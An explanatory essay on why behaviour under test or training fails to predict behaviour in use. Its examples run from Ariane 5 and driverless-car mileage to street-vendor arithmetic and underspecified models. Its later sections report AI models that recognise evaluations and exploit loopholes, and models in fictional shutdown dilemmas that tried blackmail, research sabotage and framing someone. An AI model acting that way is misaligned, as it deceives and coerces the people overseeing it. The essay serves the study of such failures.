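# Why behaviour under test and training conditions fails to predict behaviour in use

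## What a test result assumes about use

A test puts a product or a person through selected tasks under controlled conditions to predict how they will perform later, when nobody controls the conditions. Carmakers run engines on a test bench before they sell the car. Schools examine pupils, and employers use the grades to predict how well those pupils will do at work. AI companies run a new model through thousands of questions before customers get it. People who rely on these results make much the same assumption each time, that good performance in the test means good performance outside it.

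Predicting behaviour in use from a test score assumes that the test conditions are representative, meaning that the behaviour measured under them matches behaviour in use within some stated margin. This assumption is rarely stated alongside the score. If it is false, even a perfectly accurate measurement can lead to a bad forecast. Psychologists and education researchers worked out much of the theory in the middle of the twentieth century, and it applies to software with little change.

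Training is the period in which a system acquires its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two stages of training for current AI models. In pre-training, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it learns general patterns. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. Testing then measures what training has produced. The test conditions are the inputs, tools, people and surroundings present during the test. Deployment, or use, is the period in which the system does real work for real users.

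Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, and they keep updating it after release. They may also test something different from what people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, but the public uses ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

### External validity

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave this problem its usual name, external validity, in 1957. For experiments on teaching, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) distinguished internal validity, which is whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment itself, from external validity, which is how far the finding holds for other populations, settings, treatments and measures. A careful trial may show that a new reading course raised scores in one school,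 but even a more careful trial there could not show whether the course would raise scores in the next town.

Campbell and Stanley argued that, strictly, an experiment shows an effect only for the conditions its participants had in common, which range from age and intelligence to barometric pressure and the "orientation of the stars". Every generalisation goes beyond those conditions, so researchers have to guess which ones matter. They can ignore the magnetic field when studying teaching, for example, but not when studying iron bars. In making these guesses, they assume that the closer two events are in time, space and other measurable respects, the more they tend to follow the same laws, which Campbell and Stanley called the "stickiness" of nature. Campbell and Stanley therefore advised making the experiment as similar to the conditions of application as internal validity allows.

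In one of their examples, nine school systems turn a researcher down and a tenth accepts. The tenth almost certainly has higher morale, less fear of inspection and more zeal for improvement than the average school. If these qualities raise marks equally with and without the new course, they don't bias the result, because the researcher measures only the difference between the two groups. But if they make the course itself work better, the result will overstate how well it would work in an average school. A product safety test is more vulnerable to favourable conditions because it usually gives an absolute figure, such as one failure in a thousand, with no comparison group to cancel out their effect.

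The definition of external validity later narrowed and then widened again. In 1979 Cook and Campbell limited it to generalising to and across populations of persons, settings and times. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) brought treatments and outcomes back in. Its example is Head Start, an American programme for poor children. If Head Start improved the reading scores of African American children in Memphis in the 1980s, would a partly similar programme starting tomorrow improve the mathematics scores of Hispanic children in Dallas? Answering this means generalising from one setting to a different one that is no broader, as we also do when we apply a laboratory test result to a customer's office.

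In their chapter on the types of validity, Shadish and colleagues say that validity is a property of inferences, never of methods. They open with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that Hans was responding to subtle signs of when the questioners expected him to start and stop. Hans tapped the correct answers, but it was wrong to conclude from them that he could do arithmetic. So we can't judge whether a test is valid until we know what someone wants to conclude from it.

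Campbell and Stanley themselves made a respectable case for unrepresentative experiments. Physics and chemistry advanced without any attention to representativeness, and artificial conditions are often the only way to separate variables. That defence works for a scientist who wants to know what causes what, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know how often a product will fail next year.

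### Sampling situations as carefully as people

Since the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik had demanded, more radically, that researchers draw situations from the environment in which people actually live, much as a pollster draws respondents from a population. He called this representative design. His colleagues scrutinised how experimenters chose their subjects, but generalised from a few convenient situations. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) reports that he called this a "double standard". A study of 500 people in two situations, for example, has a sample of only two for any question about situations. *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design* (Wolf, 2005) reprints his 1949 complaint that the typical study had an adequate number of people but "a pitifully small ecological N".

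Brunswik tried his own remedy in 1944. For four weeks an experimenter periodically followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The experimenter then measured the object. This produced a sample of 180 situations from her ordinary life. Wolf notes that, at the extreme, the design permits a single subject. Testing a single AI model is close to that extreme, because there is one subject and a great many situations to sample.

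Brunswik conceded several of the serious objections to his method. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), he admitted that it was "a formidable task in practice" and would ideally take research projects on a scale unheard of in his field. A deeper problem is that someone must say which situations belong to the population being sampled, and Brunswik granted that his 1944 study had never defined this precisely. This is even harder for a product that nobody has used, because the population of situations does not exist yet.

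Even researchers sympathetic to Brunswik's ideas have mostly not tested people on representative cases. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 143 studies of how people make judgements, about half of them by researchers in Brunswik's tradition. In 42 studies from that tradition, the researchers made up the cases they showed to participants. Of these, 33 used factorial designs, which combine every level of every feature equally often, including combinations that may never occur in life. Only three combined features in a representative way. Researchers outside the tradition did no worse, doing so in seven of 56 studies.

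### The failure rate as a weighted sum

The reason for sampling situations comes down to arithmetic. Divide the situations that a system meets into kinds. Each kind has a weight *w*, its share of all situations, and a failure rate *f*, the share of those situations in which the system fails. The overall failure rate is

*R* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Suppose a machine that reads addresses on parcels fails on 0.1% of printed labels, 2% of handwritten ones and 20% of damaged ones. The engineers' test set consists almost entirely of printed labels, but the sorting depot gets a larger share of handwritten and damaged ones.

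| Label | Failure rate | Share of test | Adds to test result | Share of use | Adds to rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 60% | 0.06% |
| Handwritten | 2% | 9% | 0.18% | 30% | 0.60% |
| Damaged | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 10% | 2.00% |
| All labels | | 100% | **0.47%** | 100% | **2.66%** |

The machine fails more than five times as often in the depot as in the test, only because the mix of labels has changed. It still reads each kind of label exactly as well as before. Damaged labels alone account for 1.8 of the 2.19 percentage points of difference.

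The general expression for the gap between use and test has two parts:

*R*(use) − *R*(test) = Σ [*w*(use) − *w*(test)] × *f*(test) + Σ *w*(use) × [*f*(use) − *f*(test)]

The part with the difference in weights covers errors in the mix of situations, and the part with the difference in failure rates covers changes in how well the system does the same kind of task once it is in use. In the parcel example, the second part is zero.

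A wrong mix is the easiest error to repair. If the engineers know the depot's real mix, they can keep their measured failure rates and weight them by that mix. But they still need to test enough labels of each kind. A test of 1,000 labels contains ten damaged ones, and there is roughly an 11% chance that the machine reads all ten correctly. The engineers would then measure a failure rate of zero for damaged labels and, even with the other two rates right, forecast an overall rate of 0.66%, about a quarter of the true figure.

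Sometimes a test leaves out a kind of situation altogether. Suppose someone removes the damaged labels from the test set as spoiled data. The measured failure rate falls to 0.27%, and reweighting can't correct the forecast because nobody has measured a failure rate for damaged labels, which make up 10% of those in use. The engineers could say only that the failure rate in use lies between 0.66%, if the machine reads every damaged label, and 10.66%, if it reads none.

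The surroundings can also change the failure rates themselves. If poor light in the depot raises failures on handwriting from 2% to 6%, the overall rate in use becomes 3.86%, even if the engineers got every weight right. New staff or a different camera could have the same effect.

The last source of error is that a system may behave differently because it is under test. Campbell and Stanley used the term "reactive arrangements" for this effect in people, as when pupils who know they are in an experiment start to treat the procedure as clues to what the experimenter wants. Some diesel cars ran software that recognised the official emissions test, and some AI models can now tell an evaluation from ordinary use. In such cases the failure rate for the same kind of situation depends on whether the system is being observed, so a longer test of the same sort only gives a more precise estimate of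 the rate under observation, not the rate in use.

The remedy, where one exists, is to remove whatever reveals the test. Campbell and Stanley's model was a study that Page published in 1958. Teachers rolled a marked die to decide which pupils would get written comments on an ordinary examination, and the next scheduled examination was used to measure the effect. The study covered 74 teachers, 12 school systems and 2,139 pupils, and as far as anyone could tell no pupil knew about it. It addressed both the mix of situations and the awareness of being tested, though few treatments are as easy to hide as a comment on an exam paper.

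Any of these errors can make a test result too high or too low. If the two mixes in the table were exchanged, so that the engineers tested on the rough one and the depot got mostly print, the test would forecast a failure rate of 2.66% for a machine that will fail 0.47% of the time. Something like this seems to have happened in psychology. In a standard experiment, people say which of two cities is larger and how sure they are, and they are typically overconfident. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suspected that this was due to the choice of questions. Someone who assumes that the city with the busier airport is larger will usually be right, but will be wrong about Atlanta and Baltimore. If the experimenter favours pairs like that, the rule will fail more often in the experiment than it usually does.

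In a 1991 study that Dhami and colleagues recount, people who answered randomly drawn questions about German cities were right 71.7% of the time and 70.8% confident on average, so their confidence nearly matched their accuracy. On a selected set of questions, they were right 52.9% of the time but 66.7% confident. A later review of 130 data sets found the same pattern, with marked overconfidence on selected questions and almost none on representative ones.

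An unrepresentative test does not always mislead. Dhami and colleagues also found nine studies that compared how people made judgements under more and less representative conditions, and three reported no difference. The formula allows for this. If a system fails equally often in every kind of situation, the weights do not affect the result, so any mix of test situations will give the same failure rate. But one can only establish that the failure rates are equal by knowing them, including those in use.

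### The evaluation gap in AI

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-deployment tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a general-purpose AI system will be in the world. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judge that these tests often overstate practical usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. The term has since entered policy debate. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that the gap needs to be closed promptly.

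The causes that Bengio and colleagues list fit the formula fairly well. Many tests cover a narrow set of tasks and miss whole kinds of situation. Others are out of date. Some are contaminated, meaning that the model has already seen the test questions in training and so fails them less often than fresh questions of the same kind. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Customers soon find out when a test overstates usefulness, but Bengio and colleagues worry more that dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release.

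## Test conditions that are a poor sample of use

The parcel machine, whose test had the wrong mix of situations, was an invented example with mild consequences. The tests for Europe's Ariane 5 rocket completely left out the situation that mattered on its first flight, on 4 June 1996.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

An Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which engineers had carried over from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. This system measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the results to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles.

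Part of the unit's software aligns its sensors before launch and assumes that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 5 this software had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. The feature came from earlier Ariane rockets, where it allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, and it had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it. The Board presumed that the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

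In flight, the alignment software calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't go above 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large to fit. The conversion had no protection against this, so the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required. The backup unit was running identical software and had failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and made a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

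The engineers had analysed every conversion, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below a target of 80%, because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. So the supplier tested the unit in environmental conditions harsher than any expected on Ariane 5, but never tested it against the Ariane 5 trajectory.

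The project had a second chance to find the fault when it simulated complete flights. It originally planned to put the real units in the simulation and feed them artificial signals. In 1992 it decided to use software models instead, because the engineers considered the units already qualified, the electronics could not produce precise enough signals, and failures could not be simulated with real equipment. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it would have been better to give up some precision and test the whole system. After the accident, a simulation with the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

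Ariane 4's record was good evidence about Ariane 4, but a hundred more successful flights would not have revealed the fault, because the value could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's trajectory. The backup unit did not help either. Duplicate parts protect against random breakdowns, which seldom affect both at once, but two copies of the same program fail together when they get the same bad input.

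### Testing in proportion to use

Software engineers have a standard tool for avoiding this kind of mistake, the operational profile. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines it as the complete set of a system's operations with their probabilities, where an operation is a major task that returns control to the system when it is complete. John Musa, a software engineer who promoted the method, gives part of the profile of Fone Follower, a telephone product, as an example (Musa, 1999). Answered voice calls for customers without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17% and fax calls 15%. Testers planning 1,000 runs would therefore give 180 to the first kind, 170 to the second and 150 to the third. AI developers can do something similar by sampling real conversations.

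Testing in these proportions tends to find the most troublesome faults first, because users would run into those most often. Faults can differ enormously in how often they cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running, so removing one of them would do almost nothing for reliability. They also report that testers had drawn representative cases under realistic industrial conditions, and that later use had confirmed the predictions.

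A profile describes one population of users, however, and the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A profile can also be too coarse. "Measure the rocket's movement during the first 40 seconds" would be a single operation with the same probability on both Ariane 4 and Ariane 5. Testers also have to draw the inputs within each operation from actual use, and the problem on Ariane 5 was entirely in those inputs.

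### What a run without failures shows

If testers do manage to draw *n* independent trials from use and the system passes every one, they can put a plausible upper limit on the failure rate, but they can't conclude that it is zero.

If the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the probability that it passes all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To get a bound with 95% confidence, we look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

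(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%, because a higher rate would have given less than a 5% chance of a clean run. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure. That number rises to about 4.6 million for 99% confidence, or to about 4.7 million for 95% confidence if one trial fails.

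The rule applies to each kind of situation separately. Suppose the parcel machine reads all ten damaged labels in its test correctly. The approximation is rough with so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, so the machine might still fail on about a quarter of damaged labels.

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. If the testers repair a fault, they have a new system, and the repair may have introduced another fault. Littlewood and Strigini could see no way to gain confidence in a repair from the software's behaviour except to run it for a long time afterwards without a failure.

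### Failure rates too low to test

The 3/*n* bound falls slowly as *n* grows, and some industries need very low failure rates. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even if a system just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft.

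In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take for a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). A single unit that exactly met the target would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. Testing ten thousand units at once would shorten that to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten.

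Butler and Finelli also considered running the tests faster than real time. If a system gets one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the 1.14 million years of testing fall to 1.32 years. The saving comes entirely from skipping the idle time between inputs. A flight control system takes in ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle time to skip.

Looking back after almost 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that engineers could now use much faster computers to simulate very long tests cheaply. The doubt is then whether engineers can trust the simulation and the program that marks each output right or wrong. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had attributed to them. How much a test can establish depends on the system and the testing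 budget.

Their 1993 paper also asks how long a system that has worked perfectly so far will go on working. If we start with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a system with *t*₀ failure-free hours behind it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for a thousand hours of testing without a failure has even odds of running for another thousand, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or strong evidence from another source. Experience with the development method can provide some evidence, but not much. If a method has succeeded on ten projects out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives it 11 chances in 12 of succeeding on the next.

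Testing automated cars raises the same problem. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat the human record. The first row of their results below applies the 3/*n* rule.

| Miles of driving needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
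|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All three rows use 95% confidence, and the last also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The mileage in the second row is so much larger because it takes about 96 deaths to estimate a death rate that precisely. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that automated cars were safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries.

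*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message on a system-safety mailing list, objects that this treats the car as if we knew nothing about it except its mileage. Nobody would build one without many precautions, so driving adds to existing confidence. That seems right, but the writer adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on confidence before it.

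Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has almost reached the smallest of the figures for deaths. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The zero-failure formula doesn't apply to those miles, because at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes the death of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of one in September 2025, fell, and was hit by another car. The human figure counts deaths regardless of blame, so this one counts too. Even if it were the only death, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate for 2013. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

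Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare their rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The areas need to be the same because Waymo's figures come only from city streets. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched the human figures to the types of vehicle, types of road and places in which Waymo operated. Without that matching, the difference could reflect easier roads. Place does seem to matter, since Clubic also describes a study by American insurers' research institute that found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers overall, but 4% more in Austin. Most of this evidence comes from cars that were already carrying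 passengers, so it was not available when the decision to let them carry passengers was made.

### Correcting the mix afterwards

Testers who know the real mix can apply it to a finished test one failure at a time. They multiply each failure by the ratio of how often its kind of situation occurs in use to how often it occurred in the test:

*R*(use) ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(use)/*w*(test), added up over the failures

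Take the parcel machine again, with a test of 10,000 labels and results exactly in line with its true failure rates.

| Label | Failures in test | Share of use ÷ share of test | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 9 | 60% ÷ 90% = 0.67 | 6 |
| Handwritten | 18 | 30% ÷ 9% = 3.33 | 60 |
| Damaged | 20 | 10% ÷ 1% = 10 | 200 |
| All labels | 47 | | **266** |

Dividing 266 by 10,000 gives 2.66%, the true rate in the depot. But this result is less certain than one from a test of the same size that had the depot's mix from the start. Its standard error is about 0.42 percentage points, compared with 0.15, because each failure on a damaged label now counts as ten, so a few more or fewer of them by chance will change the result a lot.

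If the test left out a kind of situation, the ratio for that situation would have a divisor of zero, and there would be no failures to multiply. For example, no adjustment to the results from Ariane 4 trajectories could have produced a failure rate for Ariane 5, whose trajectory was outside their range. An engineer would have had to extrapolate from a model of how the unit worked, and a good enough model would have included the 16-bit limit.

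A less obvious failure occurs when the categories are too broad. If every damaged label in the test has a light crease and many in the depot are torn in half, the test frequency of "damaged" is above zero, so the calculation can be done, but the answer is wrong. For software, it can be very hard to know which differences matter. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could yet describe how demanding one software environment was compared with another, so nobody could test a program in one and predict its reliability in the other.

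### Deliberately hard tests

The same arithmetic can justify an unrepresentative test. Suppose that one situation in 10,000 is hard, and that the system fails in 5% of hard situations and never in others. Its overall failure rate is five in a million, so testers who sample from ordinary use will need 200,000 trials to see one failure on average. If they test 1,000 hard situations instead, they will see about 50 failures. In this method, called importance sampling, they then multiply the measured 5% by one in 10,000 to estimate the overall rate, with a standard error of about 14% of its value.

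It works only if the testers know that hard situations make up one in 10,000, and that the system never fails in the others. The hard test can't establish the second condition, because it covers only the danger the testers thought of. Even if they also try 1,000 ordinary situations without a failure, the 3/*n* rule still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3% there, which is 600 times the rate they are trying to measure.

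Physical engineers have another reason to use harsh tests. A beam that holds twice its intended load will almost certainly hold the intended load, and if heat wears out a component faster, a few weeks in an oven may stand in for years of service. This is also called accelerated testing, but unlike the method Butler and Finelli considered, it changes the conditions as well as the speed. Both examples assume a known stress and performance that gets steadily worse as the stress rises. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software usually meets neither assumption. It fails on particular combinations of events that may not look stressful, so they regard stress testing of software mainly as a debugging aid, not a way to measure reliability.

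Ariane 5's inertial reference unit passed tests in harsher surroundings than it would ever meet, but those tests did not guard against a number growing too large for its software. That number rose with horizontal velocity, so testers who fed the unit higher and higher simulated velocities until something broke would very probably have found the limit, even without knowing the rocket's trajectory.

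Testing a system on the hardest cases is worthwhile when the aim is to find and fix faults, because a fault is worth knowing about however it was found. But the raw score from such a test can't predict how often the system will fail in use. A system may fail 30% of the hardest cases and almost never fail in use, or pass them all and still fail on something ordinary.

A hard test can also support a forecast about a specific danger if we know how often that danger occurs in use. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 miles of city driving. An automated car that passes 3,000 staged trials of this situation has a failure rate of at most 0.1% in it, or at most one such failure per 100 million miles. Showing this on ordinary roads would take 300 million miles of driving. The forecast requires the staged pedestrians to step out the way real ones do, at the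 same range of speeds and distances and in the same light.

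## Training in one setting and behaviour in another

A child at a market stall who prices ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each is doing the same sum as a pupil who multiplies 35 by 10. Research on children who sell in markets suggests that it would still be a serious mistake to expect the same failure rate in both cases, because a skill can stay tied to the setting in which a person learned it.

### Arithmetic at the stall and at school

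*Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) studied four boys and a girl, aged 9 to 15, who sold goods on the streets of Recife, Brazil, and had between one and eight years of schooling. The interviewers posed as customers and asked 63 questions about what purchases would cost and how much change they would get. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal test, whose 99 questions used the same numbers and operations, some as word problems and some as bare sums.

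The children correctly answered 98.2% of the questions at the stall, 73.7% of the word problems and 36.8% of the sums given without context. The formal test always came second, so any benefit from practice should have raised its scores.

The children also changed their method. One 12-year-old priced the ten coconuts by adding the price of three at a time (105, 210, 315), then the price of one more to reach 350. On paper, the children tried to follow the routines they had learned at school and often confused the addition routines with the multiplication ones.

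Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, tested 1,436 working children in the markets of Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 pupils from nearby schools who had never sold anything. Undercover buyers asked for odd quantities so that the children could not have memorised the price. A buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, and pay the 37-rupee total with a 200-rupee note. Among 201 children in Kolkata, at least 95% got each of three such sales right by their second try. But only 32% of them could divide a three-digit number by a single digit in a standard Indian school test, although only 13% had left school before finishing the year in which this is taught.

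In Delhi, scores fell as the problems became less like sales at the child's own stall. Of 400 working children, 96% could price their own goods at the usual price and 88% at a new price. When the researchers added a second item, 69% succeeded, and 61% did when the goods were also sold in unfamiliar units. More children dropped the method that worked for them as the problems came to look more like school. The share who used pen and paper rose from 4% for goods from their own stall to 41% for two items in unfamiliar units, and to 58% for sums with no story attached.

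The pupils had the opposite difficulty. In a Delhi sample, 56% of them could do written division, compared with 15% of the working children. The researchers then set up a pretend market for another group of pupils, with a time limit and no pen or paper. They also gave both pupils and working children a word problem meant to be equally familiar to each. In it, a boy called Vishal has 200 rupees and buys two vegetables. Peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and he takes 450 grams, while tomatoes cost 90 and he takes 200 grams. The children had to work out how much money he had left.

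| Task | Working children correct | Pupils correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sale in a market (real for working children, pretend for pupils) | 85% | 10% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, pen and paper allowed | 45% | 59% |
| Vishal's shopping, no pen and paper, first attempt | 36% | 1% |

How well the pupils did depended heavily on the conditions. In an earlier version of the pretend market, which allowed paper and unlimited time, between 51% and 69% of pupils got each sale right. Many relied on slow methods, such as turning a multiplication into a long addition, that would have been impractical with a customer waiting.

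Banerjee and colleagues checked several other explanations. Paying children for correct answers made no measurable difference in either group. Encouragement lowered the working children's stress but did not raise their scores, and hints did not help. The researchers accepted rounded prices in the market problems, as shopkeepers there do, which must have helped a little. The comparison between the two groups is imperfect, because nobody assigned children to markets at random and the Delhi pupils had on average a full grade more schooling. But differences between the groups cannot explain why the same child succeeds at the stall and fails on the school test.

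Some skill carries over between settings. Saxe (1988), in *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, found that Brazilian candy sellers who went to school used street methods on school problems and limited parts of school mathematics in their selling. In India, the working children who were still in school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the problem about Vishal's shopping. How much carries over seems to vary with the children and the task, and we can't predict it from a high score at the stall.

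### Many rules that fit the same training data

Machine learning has a more exact version of this problem. A learning system searches for a rule that gives the right outputs for its training examples, and usually many rules do.

Suppose a machine learns to separate foreign parcels from domestic ones. In its training data, every foreign parcel has a blue customs sticker and no domestic parcel does. In the depot, some foreign parcels have lost their sticker, and some domestic parcels have one because they were sent in reused boxes. Four rules fit the training data perfectly. The machine could call a parcel foreign if the address names a foreign country, if the parcel has a sticker, if either is true, or only if both are.

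| Parcel | Share of training | Share of use | Country | Sticker | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, with sticker | 20% | 16% | right | right | right | right |
| Domestic, no sticker | 80% | 72% | right | right | right | right |
| Foreign, no sticker | 0% | 4% | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Domestic, with sticker | 0% | 8% | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| **Failure rate in use** | | | **0%** | **12%** | **8%** | **4%** |

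All four rules have a failure rate of zero in training. The same would be true on a held-out test, which uses examples that the developers set aside from the same collection before training. A million more parcels from that collection would not distinguish the rules, because the country and the sticker match on every one.

The number of rules that fit grows very quickly. With *k* yes-or-no features there are 2ᵏ possible combinations. If the training data cover *m* of these, a rule has to give the right answer on those *m* but can give either answer on each of the rest, so the number of rules that fit is

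2^(2ᵏ − *m*)

In the parcel example, *k* and *m* are both 2, which gives four rules. With ten features there are 1,024 combinations. Even if training covers 900 of them, 124 are left uncovered, so 2¹²⁴ rules (about 2 × 10³⁷) still fit.

Learning methods are biased towards some of these rules over others, often simpler ones, and could not generalise without such a bias. But a patch of blue is easier to detect than the name of a country, so here a bias towards simple rules may well select the wrong one.

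Rare exceptions in the data may not help much. If one parcel in 1,000 breaks the pattern, a training set of 1,000 parcels has about a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains one, the sticker rule still gets 99.9% of the parcels right, and a developer could easily mistake the one error for a mislabelled example.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that models with nearly equal accuracy on held-out data can perform differently on other kinds of data. They trained the same image classifier many times, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the parameters' starting values. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary held-out images but differed much more on distorted ones, such as pixelated pictures. Models that detect eye disease also diverged on images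 from a type of camera that was absent from training. The researchers called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. A developer who compares such models by their held-out scores cannot tell which will do better with the new camera.

Systems that act can also learn the wrong aim. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the program often ran past it to the end. Placing the coin randomly in a small percentage of the training levels made this failure much rarer, but a designer has to suspect the problem before making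 that change.

The working children gave wrong answers on the school test, so anyone marking it could see there was a problem. The game-playing program still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies as well as before, and would have scored highly on a test of how skilfully it moved through a level.

### How far alignment training spreads

Alignment training is meant to make an AI model act as its developers intend, for instance honestly and without harming people. Developers can cover only a small part of the situations the model will face, so they depend on good behaviour spreading to the rest. Findings from 2026 studies differ on how far it spreads.

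Anthropic found a gap of this kind in the training of its own Claude models. In 2025 it had tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system read a firm's emails and learned that it was about to be shut down and that the man in charge of the shutdown was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the Claude 4 models behaved badly in these dilemmas largely because nearly all their alignment training had consisted of chat. In the dilemmas, the models worked as agents, meaning they could take actions with tools such as email. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name.

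The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The size of each set is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Additional training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
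| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

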